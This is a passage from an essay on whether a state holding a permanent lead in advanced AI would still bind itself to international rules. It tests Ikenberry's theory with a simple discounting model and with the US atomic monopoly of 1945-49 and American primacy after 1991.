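- h is the erosion rate, the chance of losing the lead in any year.
- β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. At β = 0.95, a unit next year is worth 0.95 of a unit now.

Two episodes that Ikenberry describes illustrate what c and e might contain. Between 1993 and 1995, the Clinton administration tried to make Japan accept numerical targets for its imports and threatened sanctions to sell more American cars. Japan largely resisted, although the United States was growing stronger relative to it, and the rules of the new World Trade Organization then made such unilateral sanctions illegal. The concessions that Washington could no longer extract belong in c. In Iraq in 2004, the United States could not call on NATO as a body, so it had to press and persuade governments one at a time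 to hold its coalition together. The effort that standing obligations would have spared it belongs in e.

Suppose the leader is ahead this year. Binding costs it c − e. There is a chance h that it will be behind from next year onwards, and the model assumes that it never recovers. The rules would then protect g in every later year, and the whole stream is worth

g + βg + β²g + … = g/(1 − β)

in the year when it begins. Seen from one year earlier, the stream is worth βg/(1 − β). The leader is therefore paying c − e for a chance h of needing protection worth βg/(1 − β), and binding pays when

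c − e < g·β·h/(1 − β).

The comparison is the same in every year the leader is still ahead, so adding up the years does not change the answer. With β = 0.95, β/(1 − β) is 19, and the right-hand side becomes 19·h·g. The table gives the largest net yearly loss worth accepting at three levels of patience.

| Erosion rate (h) | Average length of the lead | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
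| 5% | 20 years | 0.45g | 0.95g | 4.95g |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 0.045g | 0.095g | 0.495g |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.009g | 0.019g | 0.099g |
| 0 | no end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example with invented numbers, c is 4 units a year, e is 2 and g is 3. Binding is worthwhile if 57h is greater than 2, which requires an erosion rate above about 3.5% a year, equivalent to an average lead shorter than about 28 years. The leader should therefore bind itself at 5% but not at 0.5%, where it would give up 2 units a year for protection worth less than 0.3.

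A low erosion rate can still matter if losing the lead would be very bad. A state that had ruled others by force for a century might face their revenge, and if rules were worth 25 units a year to it after its fall instead of 3, binding itself would be worthwhile even at an erosion rate of 0.5%. Patience also strengthens the incentive. A government that valued the distant future almost as highly as the present would insure against risks that most governments ignore, so it may not see its lead as permanent when a less patient government would.

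When h is exactly zero, the severity of a fall and the leader's patience make no difference. The leader will never need the protection, so it will give up nothing for it, and binding is worthwhile only if e is greater than c. The model also assumes that the leader knows h, which no real government would.

AI would probably change the other quantities too. If it makes a lead larger, c rises, because the leader can take more from the others and so gives up more by restraining itself, at least until they have little left to take. If it lowers the cost of coercion, e falls. If automation in the example cut the cost of enforcement from 3 to 0.5 for a dominating leader and from 1 to 0.2 for a bound one, the saving from binding would shrink from 2 units to 0.3. Binding would then be worthwhile only at erosion rates above about 6.5%, or for leads that last fifteen years or less on average. Lower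 enforcement costs can therefore end the case for binding even when everyone expects the lead to erode.

### Coercion without soldiers

If its lead cannot erode, a state no longer needs rules to protect it after a decline. The strongest of Ikenberry's remaining reasons for accepting them is that they reduce the need for enforcement, which benefits the leader from the first year. He thinks that changing what other states want works better over time than punishing or rewarding each thing they do.

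Force has usually been expensive and unreliable because it needs people. Garrisons need pay, informers may lie, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes how superintelligence could remove these limits through millions of robotic police, AI systems that check every citizen for signs of dissent, and near-perfect lie detection. A single ruler could program the robots to obey, which would end coups and popular revolts.

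Aschenbrenner is describing a dictator's control of his own country, and ruling foreign countries would be harder. The leading state would have to put its machines on territory where another government, with its own police and perhaps its own AI, wanted them gone. But the same tools would let an occupier use fewer people, which would reduce the casualties and mutinies that have often made occupations unpopular at home. His 2024 account is a forecast, and nobody has tested anything like it on that scale. It shows that e could become small but doesn't estimate how small.

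One objection is that force produces little besides obedience. In *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, Ikenberry argues that advanced industrial economies depend on educated workers, fast flows of information and specialized organizations, and that these conditions make citizens difficult to coerce. He thinks this is partly why the Soviet Union ran into trouble. A leading state that wanted its neighbours' inventions and willing work would get little of either through closer surveillance.

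However, if AI could do most of what people can do, the neighbours' inventions and work would be less valuable to the leader. The leader would then gain less by winning consent, because coercion would take fewer resources and the leader would no longer need what only willing partners provide.

Ikenberry's comparison of Europe and East Asia shows how a leader behaves when it needs less. In Europe after 1945, the United States wanted to unite the continent, build a barrier against communism and support centrist democratic governments. It could not do these things by force, so it bargained and accepted some limits. In East Asia it was even more dominant and wanted less, so it made separate agreements with each country, which left it much freer to act. By 2005 Ikenberry saw the use of separate deals spreading. The United States had signed a bilateral trade agreement with Singapore, which supported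 its war on terrorism, and was asking dozens of governments for separate deals to get around the International Criminal Court.

The comparison is not a clean test, because Europe had several states of roughly equal size that could join one pact and East Asia did not. Still, it counts against the hope that a leader will bind itself most firmly when it is furthest ahead.

Ikenberry gives another reason for expecting the United States to keep its commitments. As economies become more connected, each government depends more on what the others do, so even the strongest has a growing need for common rules. This need would continue under a permanent lead if the leader still traded heavily. A leader that could make almost everything itself would have less need to coordinate trade, though it would still share the atmosphere with other countries and be exposed to their diseases.

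Weaker states can also make trouble for a leader they cannot overthrow. Ikenberry writes that countries unable to form an alliance against the United States can still resist and undermine its policies, and that elected leaders may win votes by refusing to give way. The realist scholar Stephen Walt makes a similar point in *America Unrivaled*. He thinks the United States is the most secure great power in history but would be less able to accomplish "positive ends" if other states became resentful or fearful.

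Ikenberry himself reports an opposing view from the political scientist William Wohlforth, who argued that American preponderance alone was enough to deter resistance, because no major power was likely to take a step that might invite "the focused enmity of the United States". If he is right, a dominant state gets much of its compliance without accepting any limits, and e is small even without robots. Voeten (2011), in *Unipolar politics as usual*, accepted the premise of Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks that American primacy faced no immediate threat. He argued, however, that one should compare the incentives states have under different distributions of power, and that this leads to different conclusions from theirs.

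A permanent leader gains no future protection by binding itself, so in the example binding is worthwhile only if domination costs at least 4 units a year more to enforce than the rules do. Costs could be that high if the weaker states have their own AI, hidden networks and good reasons to sabotage an occupier. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, it is hard to see what would make them that high.

### How much a dominant state would still want

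The cost of restraint, c, might also fall, because a country that already produces nearly everything has far less to gain from domination. If one country produced 99% of the world's output, as in Davidson's scenario, seizing everything the others made would make it only about 1% richer. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, could in principle become four times as rich by doing the same.

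Extra wealth may also matter less to a state that is already rich. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, going from 25% of world output to 100% adds two doublings, while going from 99% to 100% adds about a seventieth of one. The effect is stronger if resources in space are included, since a state that controlled nearly all of the sun's energy could leave the tiny part that reaches the Earth to other people and lose almost nothing.

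This argument explains why a rich leader might not bother to plunder its neighbours, but it explains less well why the leader would accept rules against doing so. A billionaire may give generously to a town without wanting the town council to control his money, and a state could likewise share its wealth while keeping the right to stop. If c is close to zero, even a small saving on enforcement makes binding worthwhile, but without some such benefit the leader has no reason to bind itself.

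The argument also assumes that states want wealth for what it can buy, but they may want to stay richer than others. In 1948 the American diplomat George Kennan wrote that the United States had about 50% of the world's wealth and 6.3% of its population, and that its real task was to maintain this "position of disparity" without harming its security. Ikenberry reads the memorandum as advice to keep the lead cleverly enough not to provoke resistance.

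However, Kennan's memorandum is weak evidence about how a permanent leader would behave. He wrote it early in the rivalry with the Soviet Union, when a gap in wealth also provided security. If he wanted the gap because he feared losing it, a leader that could not lose it might stop caring about it.

The desire for status is harder to satisfy in this way. Josef Joffe, another contributor to *America Unrivaled*, writes that a state in the American position seeks "position rather than possession" and should want to remain the last superpower. Only one state can hold first place, and holding it does not become tiresome the way eating more food does. A state could enjoy first place without oppressing anyone, but some governments and peoples also want deference, which they can get only if others have less freedom.

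The most serious difficulty is in security, where a lead may be permanent only because the leader prevents others from catching up, for example by interfering with their AI development. Rules that forbade this interference would let the lead erode again. The model takes h as given, but here the leader would be choosing h when it decided whether to bind itself.

In the earlier example, a dominating leader kept 7 units a year. If its interference made the lead permanent, it would keep 7 forever. A leader that bound itself would get 5 units a year while it was ahead and 4 after the others caught up, which is always less. If enforcement used up 6 units instead of 3, the dominating leader would keep only 4 a year, and binding would leave it better off until it lost its lead and no worse off afterwards. A leader can therefore have reason to accept rules that will end its lead if enforcement uses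 up enough of its gains, but otherwise it has reason to refuse the rules that weaker states need most.

The leader could in principle compromise by keeping control over the few technologies that might overturn its position and accepting binding rules on everything else, such as trade, borders and how other countries govern themselves. Aschenbrenner proposes something close to this. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on dangerous weapons and follow safety rules. He compares this to the nuclear settlement, backed by American military power, in which countries received help with peaceful uses of the technology in exchange for a ban on spreading the weapons. Under his plan, the United States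 would limit what it does to other countries but keep its superiority.

### Restraint as a value

A leader may also restrain itself because it thinks dominating others is wrong, or because it wants them to accept its position as rightful. Neither reason depends on the leader declining, so if together they are worth m units a year, a permanent leader should bind itself when e + m is greater than c.

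Ikenberry lists national identity among the sources of American support for common rules, alongside economic interdependence and the long-term management of power. He thinks a country founded on the rule of law tends to believe that relations between states should follow rules too. He claims only that this tradition is a background support for the policy. Americans held the same beliefs in periods when their government ignored other states' wishes.

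After 1945 the United States did want other countries' agreement, but that wish is hard to separate from calculation. It gave up much of its original plan for open trade because the British and other Europeans feared for their weak economies. American officials also wanted Europeans to regard the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery, as their own. Kennan's stated reason was the practical one that European responsibility would stop hostile groups from blaming the United States for every failure.

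Americans were also reluctant to rule. Ikenberry argues that Woodrow Wilson hoped to spread democracy in Europe after the First World War so that the United States would not have to manage the continent, and that the free-trade plan of the 1940s would also have needed little supervision. This reluctance restrained American power, and it would remain even if the United States no longer feared decline. But Americans were reluctant partly because they disliked the burden, and a country that could hand the work to AI might dislike it less. An indifferent leader might also neglect weaker states without promising them anything, which would revive their fear of abandonment.

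Aschenbrenner offers a moral reason that grows stronger as a lead becomes more permanent. He believes in freedom and democracy partly because "I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts experiment, competition and the correction of mistakes. A state with rivals will eventually discover that some of its ideas are bad, because others will do better without them. A state that controlled everyone permanently would lack this check, so its errors could last as long as its power. A leader that accepted this argument would want other societies to remain free to try different things, even ones it disliked.

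Only an unusually modest government would act on that thought at the moment of complete victory. Walt wrote in 2002 that great power "may or may not corrupt, but it certainly tempts", and that self-restraint was not a cardinal American virtue. Aschenbrenner himself calls the temptation to use superintelligence to crush opposition terrible and difficult to resist.

Moral motives can also erode. If each new government has a 95% chance of valuing other countries' freedom, the chance that twenty in a row will do so is only about 36%. If governments change every four years, twenty of them span eighty years, which is short compared with a permanent lead. A single government that did not share the value could undo what the others had done, and if it used its power to entrench itself, there might be no later government to repair the damage.

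This gives a well-meaning government a reason to bind itself that has nothing to do with foreign power. It might sign treaties and write limits into domestic law to restrain its successors, who could threaten its values even if no foreign state could threaten the country. The same AI that could secure a lead might also preserve a government's aims, good or bad, by copying them exactly, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest.

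A leading state may also already be bound by rules when its lead becomes permanent. The United States belongs to alliances and trade bodies that Ikenberry considers sticky, so leaving them would have drawbacks whether or not it expected to decline. Jervis adds that institutions can influence states through habit, though he says habit is not a strong force where vital interests are concerned. These reasons better explain why a state would keep old rules on tariffs or air traffic than why it would accept new rules on the use of decisive military power. A government deciding whether to limit its superintelligence would have no habit of doing so.

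### What the weaker states would accept

Besides the fear of domination and abandonment, Ikenberry gives two reasons why weaker states settle with a leader instead of waiting for its decline. Without an agreement, their immediate losses would be greater, which a country rebuilding after a war cannot easily bear. An agreement also lets them spend less on what he calls "risk premiums", meaning precautions against being dominated or abandoned.

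If the lead is permanent, the weaker state gains nothing by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that it would get 2 units a year under domination and 6 a year after the leader's decline, and that it discounts the future at β = 0.95. The leader offers it a fixed yearly income under rules that will last. At an erosion rate of 5%, the state should refuse anything below about 3.9 units, because it can hope for 6 fairly soon. At 0.5% it should accept about 2.3, and at zero it should accept anything above 2.

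Weaker states would also have nobody else to turn to. Ikenberry notes that when there is only one great power, other states cannot threaten to join a rival, and the leader loses less than they do by walking away without an agreement. But he adds that without a rival, many states no longer need the leader's protection, so the leader has less to offer. A leader in AI might replace protection with medicines, energy and technology that nobody else could make, which would strengthen its position again.

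The leader could therefore win consent with very small concessions. In the example, it would have to leave each weaker state only slightly more than it would under domination, so c would be close to zero. A small saving on enforcement would then be enough to justify an agreement. This is the most hopeful consequence of permanence for Ikenberry's theory, because permanence reduces the concessions a bargain requires as well as the leader's need for one.

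An agreement that gives weaker states little more than they would get under domination also restrains the leader little more than domination would. States that sign because they have no alternative may not accept the rules as legitimate, and the leader would have to keep monitoring them. The fewer concessions the leader needs to make to win their consent, the less it would save on enforcement.

Weaker states would also lose one of the two assurances in Ikenberry's constitutional model. If the lead never ends, their losses might still be limited, but those losses would not be temporary. Ikenberry writes that constitutional agreements make it harder for a state to turn short-term gains into a long-term advantage. A state with a permanent lead has already done this, so the rules could no longer serve that purpose.

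Some groups accept constitutions under which they will never govern. A small linguistic minority may be content in a country where it cannot win a national election, if the constitution protects its schools, courts and local councils. The arrangement works because members of the majority disagree among themselves, and judges and rival parties have their own reasons to uphold the protection. The equivalent for states facing a permanent leader would be limits that somebody inside the leading state had an interest in defending. Such limits might make the weaker states' losses bearable, if those states could believe the leader's promise to keep them.

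The leader could thus gain weaker states' consent with few concessions, but that consent would be insecure. A leader that wanted more than reluctant compliance would have to offer more than its bargaining position required, without any pressure from the other side to do so.

### Collapse, or a change of ground

Ikenberry showed that a selfish but farsighted state could gain by limiting itself, whatever its character. The argument that this logic collapses under a permanent lead doesn't require leaders to be cruel. A permanent lead removes the motive to insure against decline. The technology that secures the lead is also likely to make coercion easier, so accepting rules would no longer save the leader effort on enforcement. If the lead depends on keeping others down, binding rules would put it at risk. Only goodwill would be left, and that varies from one government to the next. Schweller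 attributed the allies' calm after the Cold War to America's intentions instead of its institutions. On this view, a permanent lead would prove him right, because restraint would depend on the leader's character.

One argument is that a state with a permanent lead might still bind itself to rules, but out of abundance instead of fear. A leader at the limit of its power gives up a great deal when it accepts rules, so it needs a strong motive, such as fear of decline. A leader that already has nearly everything gives up very little. It would gain little by taking more, weaker states would accept modest terms, and it would not need to hurt anyone to stay safe. Weak motives could then be enough, such as the remaining burden of policing billions of people, voters' dislike of ruling foreigners, or the leader's doubt about its own values.

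Abundance could well lead a permanent leader to treat others decently, and the collapse argument does little to show otherwise. But Ikenberry was explaining why a state would give up its freedom to treat them badly, and abundance would explain that only if the leader also gained something from being bound. It would gain if enforcement took substantial resources, or if its government feared what its successors might do.

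## Two past leads that looked lasting: the atomic monopoly and American power after 1991

The United States has twice held a lead that some of its officials or scholars expected to last. Between 1945 and 1949 no other country had atomic bombs, and after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 no other country was a superpower. If states bind themselves to rules mainly as insurance against decline, Americans who expected a short lead should have wanted more international rules than those who expected a long one. In 1945 many who expected a short lead did want more rules, though they also had other reasons. After 1991 the pattern is much weaker, and lately it has reversed.

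### Three years or twenty

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. The United States accepted this limit two years before it had a bomb. Neither man wanted a similar arrangement with the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy's official history *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly would win the war and then secure the peace. In September 1944 the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb as a first step towards controlling it.

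Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb within this partnership after the war. On 30 September 1944, he and the chemist James Conant estimated in a memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They wanted countries to exchange all their scientific work on atomic energy under an international organization with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world, including American ones. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents, cites two historians who think Bush and Conant were trying to correct Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that the monopoly could outlast the war. Roosevelt never received their proposal.

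General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build its own bomb because he believed it lacked the industry and good uranium ore. In April 1945 he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the United States would be much safer, and world peace much more likely, if the country stayed ahead.

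Other estimates fell between these two. In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of officials, to advise on the bomb. According to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, a meeting with industrialists on 1 June strengthened the committee's view that the American lead in production was three to ten years.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test and almost five years after Bush and Conant wrote their memorandum. Their estimate of how long this would take was slightly short, and Groves's was about five times too long. Espionage helped the Soviet programme, and Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies when Truman told him at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Any estimate that relied on secrecy was therefore out of date before the war ended.

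### Did the estimates decide the advice?

The clearest case for Ikenberry's logic comes from Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson in September 1945. Experts had told Stimson that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb. Patterson used the longest estimate in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, writing that the monopoly would end within twenty years "at the outside" and that this should guide American policy. He suggested offering to stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union would do the same. The United States could also put its existing bombs out of use, provided all three agreed that none would use the weapon without the others' consent.

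The model above, though its numbers are invented, illustrates how much could depend on the estimate. The leader gave up 2 units a year while it was ahead and gained 3 a year afterwards. If it knows exactly when its lead will end and uses a discount factor of 0.95, binding is worthwhile only if the end is less than about eighteen years away. The earlier threshold, an average of twenty-eight years, was higher because that lead might end in any year, which makes insurance more valuable. A leader would therefore accept rules if it believed Bush and Conant's estimate and refuse them if it believed Groves's.

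Patterson's second reason was that scientists had warned Stimson that war with more advanced atomic weapons might end civilization. This fear is hard to separate from the expected length of the monopoly, because an arms race needs a second country with the bomb. But the fear also makes the date when the monopoly ends less important, because a war that could destroy everyone is worth preventing whether the danger is four years away or twenty.

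Stimson came close to saying this, after changing his advice several times. In April 1945 he told Truman, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States almost certainly could not keep it indefinitely. In May he wrote in his diary that the bomb would be the "master card" in American diplomacy. In June he proposed an international committee with full powers of inspection. A few weeks later, after dealing with the Soviet delegation at Potsdam, he doubted that any system of control could work with a police state, and wondered whether the monopoly could be used to change that state. By 11 September he had decided that it could not.

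In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) then urged a direct approach to Moscow. He wrote that whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered far less than whether it would then be a willing partner. His advice depended on what he thought the monopoly could achieve and how far he thought he could trust the Soviet government.

James Byrnes, who became Secretary of State in July 1945, had also hoped that the monopoly would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. According to the Department of Energy, he returned from a conference of foreign ministers that autumn disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but with little interest in negotiating its control. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record him on 10 October as closest to Groves's views. He thought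 the government did not yet know enough about atomic energy or the future world situation to discuss international cooperation. Like Stimson, he had found the monopoly less useful than he had hoped, but he drew the opposite conclusion about rules.

Groves did not oppose international control outright. Time's *The Atomic Age* reports that he told a Senate committee the country should go on making bombs, at about $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed. Such a policy would need inspectors who could go "into every man's house", a condition few governments would have accepted, his own included. But in November he still signed a joint paper with Bush, whose proposals were far more open. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively advised the government to keep producing explosive material while it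 pursued an agreement, since the material could later fuel power stations. Someone who expected a twenty-year monopoly could support control in principle and see little harm in waiting.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed Bush, Conant and Groves to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) describes the committee's task as finding the controls and safeguards "necessary to protect this Government". David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the panel of consultants that wrote the report. The panel thought inspectors alone could not stop a government from diverting material to weapons. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, which it would spread among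 several countries.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. International control, it said, implied "an acceptance from the outset of the fact that our monopoly can not last". The report was asking Americans to exchange a monopoly they were going to lose anyway for safeguards. That argument would have had little force if Americans had believed the monopoly was permanent.

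On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, whom Truman had chosen, presented a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties for breaking the rules, and he wanted no country to be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them, but only after the system of control and its penalties were working, and he set no date for that. "Before a country is ready to relinquish any winning weapons," he said, it needed more than words to reassure it.

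Under this order of steps, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would know how to build another. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would ban the weapon and destroy their stocks within three months, and arrangements for control would follow. He also insisted on keeping the veto. On 30 December the United Nations commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the report had no effect without Soviet agreement.

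Oppenheimer (1948), who had been one of Lilienthal's consultants, thought that any explanation of the failure had to begin with the sources of Soviet policy and with American political processes. But the shortness of the American lead probably contributed too. A leader that expects to decline has a reason to offer rules, but a rival that expects to catch up has a reason to refuse them. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb. If he had thought the monopoly would last fifty years, he might have found Baruch's terms more attractive, although Washington would then have had less reason to offer them.

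The United States did bind itself in these years, but mainly to its allies and in ways that did not restrict its atomic weapons. It signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, four months before the first Soviet atomic test.

### How long American primacy would last

After 1991 scholars debated how long the United States would keep its lead in overall power, a condition they call unipolarity. Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), predicted that other great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010. He argued that countries grow at different rates, and that those able to become great powers have strong reasons to do so because they cannot rely on the dominant state's goodwill. William Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), thought American primacy could last as long as the Cold War rivalry had, more than forty years, if Washington managed it well. The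 United States led in military, economic and technological power at the same time. Oceans also separated it from its possible challengers, who would alarm their neighbours if they tried to catch up.

Their policy advice did not follow Ikenberry's logic, because the scholars who expected American primacy to last were the ones who called for generosity. Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks recommended restraint and magnanimity in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), partly because a state so far ahead could look beyond its immediate needs. Layne, who expected decline, wanted the United States to give up many of its commitments and let other powers defend themselves. Neither proposal involved much self-binding, since the United States could reverse either policy when it liked.

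Layne's expectation has a precedent in Robert Gilpin's view, described in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (Wohlforth and Ikenberry, 2014), that no state can expect to lock in a favourable share of world power, because dominance itself tends to shift power towards others. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people thought power was shifting away from the United States in this way. A permanent lead would be an exception to Gilpin's rule.

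In 2005 Ikenberry expected unipolarity to last for decades and thought China might become an equal later in the century. He thought the United States could run such a world through a liberal strategy, which would keep its power inside common rules and give other countries a say, or an imperial one, which would extend to the whole world the separate deals it had long made in East Asia. He saw pressures towards both. During the Cold War, allies accepted American power as legitimate because it helped defend them against the Soviet Union. Without that enemy, they could more easily question Washington's right to make the rules. Terrorism did not replace the Soviet threat, because it frightened some countries much more than others.

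He argued for preparing for a time after unipolarity partly as insurance against American decline. He also thought regional institutions in East Asia could shape China's behaviour while it was still rising and make its power more predictable.

### Why Bush was a puzzle

By contrast, George W. Bush's administration left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, rejected the International Criminal Court and invaded Iraq without the approval of the UN Security Council. In Ikenberry's reading of its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States would provide security for everyone, and in return other countries would have to accept that it did not follow the same rules.

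The Bush administration wanted its lead to last. Bush said in June 2002 that the United States intended to keep military strengths beyond challenge. But the administration may not have been sure that the lead would last, since a government sure of its position would have had less need to warn others against competing. Fear probably did more to change American policy than confidence in a lasting lead. In *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of *Liberal Leviathan*, Ikenberry writes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States behaved as a threatened and insecure power and resisted the restraints of the order it had built.

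Ikenberry calls the Bush administration "an extraordinary puzzle" for *After Victory*, because the strong version of his argument implied that the United States could not free itself from the order's rules. He answers that the conditions underlying the order had changed. The United States no longer had a rival, other states' sovereignty counted for less, and threats came from new places. He attributes these changes mostly to the order's success.

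The answer is reasonable, but it weakens the theory somewhat. Ikenberry now accepts that unipolarity "to some extent diminished" the American incentive to follow common rules, so a larger lead made the United States less willing to bind itself even though nobody had shown that the lead was permanent. He adds that the incentive to renegotiate the bargain grows again if Americans see their position fading. The expectation of decline is therefore still a cause, but only one of several. The lead looked just as secure in the 1990s, when the United States helped to found the World Trade Organization (WTO), as it did in the Bush years, so its expected length cannot explain why the two periods differed so much.

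Barack Obama's presidency fits the theory better. He took office just after the financial crisis, when talk of American decline was common, and his administration tried to bring China, India and other rising states into the leadership of existing institutions. Ikenberry (2018), in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, describes the offer as a grand bargain in which the rising states would get a larger role in return for accepting the rules and carrying more of the burden.

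### Loosening ties while expecting decline

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on climate change. In April he announced tariffs on imports from almost every country, many of them far above the limits the United States had accepted in the World Trade Organization. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the United Nations framework convention on climate change. The list did not include NATO, the International Monetary Fund or the United Nations itself.

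His officials did not justify this by saying that American primacy would last forever. In January 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called unipolarity an anomaly produced by the end of the Cold War and said the world was bound to have several great powers again. The White House's National Security Strategy, published late that year, criticized earlier foreign policy elites for seeking permanent American domination of the world. But the administration's AI plan of July 2025 aimed at unchallenged technological dominance, so the administration may have expected America's overall lead to shrink while hoping for a lasting lead in AI.

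On Ikenberry's logic, a government that foresees a world of several great powers should strengthen the rules that will protect it there. One explanation for why the administration did the opposite is that it did not think the rules would protect it. Ikenberry himself writes in the 2018 essay that the order's openness made China's rise possible. A leader that sees its rules enriching its main rival may regard them as a cause of its decline. In the model, this would make g, the value of the rules after the lead has gone, small or even negative, and a higher erosion rate would then give the leader no reason to bind itself.

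Another explanation is domestic politics. Ikenberry blames the Western democracies' inward turn on nationalist and populist upheavals, which have little to do with forecasts of national power. An elected government may also care much more about the next four years than about later decades.

In his 2018 essay, written during Trump's first term, Ikenberry answers critics who expect the international order to decline with the United States. These critics, including Gilpin and Wohlforth, treat international order as a by-product of concentrated power. Ikenberry replies that the order is separate from American dominance. Its rules on sovereignty are centuries older than American power, and its trade rules also protect China and India. He notes that the United States has always accepted some of these rules and refused others, such as the Law of the Sea Convention. He argues that rising states mostly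 want more authority within the system and have little interest in overthrowing it.

Some evidence since then supports him. In 2025 the head of the WTO, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, estimated that about 72% of world trade still took place on the organization's terms, down from about 80%. This supports the claim that rules can outlast the power that made them. It is weaker support for the claim that a leader will bind itself. If other countries will keep the rules going anyway, the leader can leave now and hope to return when it needs them, though others may have rewritten them by then.

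The 2025–26 withdrawals are also the first serious chance to test, as Schweller proposed in 2002, whether states break the rules less and less often even while the dominant state declines. The United States has been breaking more of them, which favours Schweller. The weaker version of Ikenberry's claim, that a president who broke away would be punished, is harder to judge so soon. In January 2026 Canada agreed to cut tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and the European Union concluded a trade agreement with India. Both had their own reasons, but American tariffs made other partners more attractive, which is the kind of penalty Ikenberry predicted.

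### What a permanent lead would change

Nobody in either case planned for a permanent lead. The longest estimate in 1945 was twenty years, and Wohlforth was thinking of several decades. In the model, average leads of twenty and forty-five years correspond to erosion rates of 5% and about 2% a year. We cannot infer from American behavior at those rates how a state would behave if its lead did not erode, or how quickly the incentive to bind itself fades as the erosion rate approaches zero.

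The atomic monopoly also fell far short of decisive military power. According to figures the government later declassified, the United States had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. It could not have ruled the Soviet Union with them, so its decision to negotiate is weak evidence of what a state with a decisive advantage would do. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Truman's government did not adopt the idea, but attacking would have meant another world war. A leader that could do the same thing with little risk or loss might decide differently.

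Both cases also involve the United States, so they reflect a single political tradition. In both, the country had recently fought beside the states it was trying to reassure. A one-party state with the same lead might have behaved differently in 1946 or 2002, but neither case shows how.

A permanent lead would remove one reason for restraint, but American history suggests that a leader doesn't need to be sure of permanence before it loosens its ties to rules and institutions. Bush's administration resisted rules while its lead was large and its fears were high, and Trump's left institutions while expecting other great powers to rise.

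Finally, leaders act on forecasts, and the forecasts of how long these two leads would last were poor. In 1945 Groves expected the atomic monopoly to last about twenty years. That belief was enough to make delay look safe, but the monopoly lasted only four years. Layne expected unipolarity to be over by 2010, and scholars still disagree about when, or whether, it ended. A mistaken belief that a lead in AI was permanent could weaken the incentive to accept rules just as much as a correct one.

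## Not knowing who will lead, or for how long

A state that knew its lead was permanent would not need rules to protect it in case it fell behind, but no government will ever know that. Until the race to build advanced AI is over, nobody knows who will win, and a state that has pulled ahead still cannot be sure that the others will never catch up. It also has to decide how far to trust its own forecasters, since Groves expected the American atomic monopoly to last about five times longer than it did. Some of these doubts give a state reasons to accept rules, while others make it more likely to delay or race.

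### A lead that may or may not be permanent

In the earlier model, the leader knew the rate at which its lead would erode. Suppose instead that it believes its lead is permanent with probability q and will otherwise erode at 5% a year. It must decide now whether to accept lasting rules. As before, a leader that binds itself gives up c − e in each year that it is ahead, the rules protect g in each year after it falls behind, and the discount factor is 0.95.

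At that discount factor, 1 unit a year forever is worth 20 units today. If the lead erodes at 5% a year, the leader can expect to be ahead for 10.26 of those 20 discounted years and behind for the other 9.74. If the lead is permanent, it is ahead for all 20. Binding is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − q) × 9.74 × g > [20q + 10.26 × (1 − q)] × (c − e).

| Chance that the lead is permanent (q) | Discounted years of paying | Discounted years of protection | How many times c − e the rules must protect |
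|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 204 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | no amount is enough |

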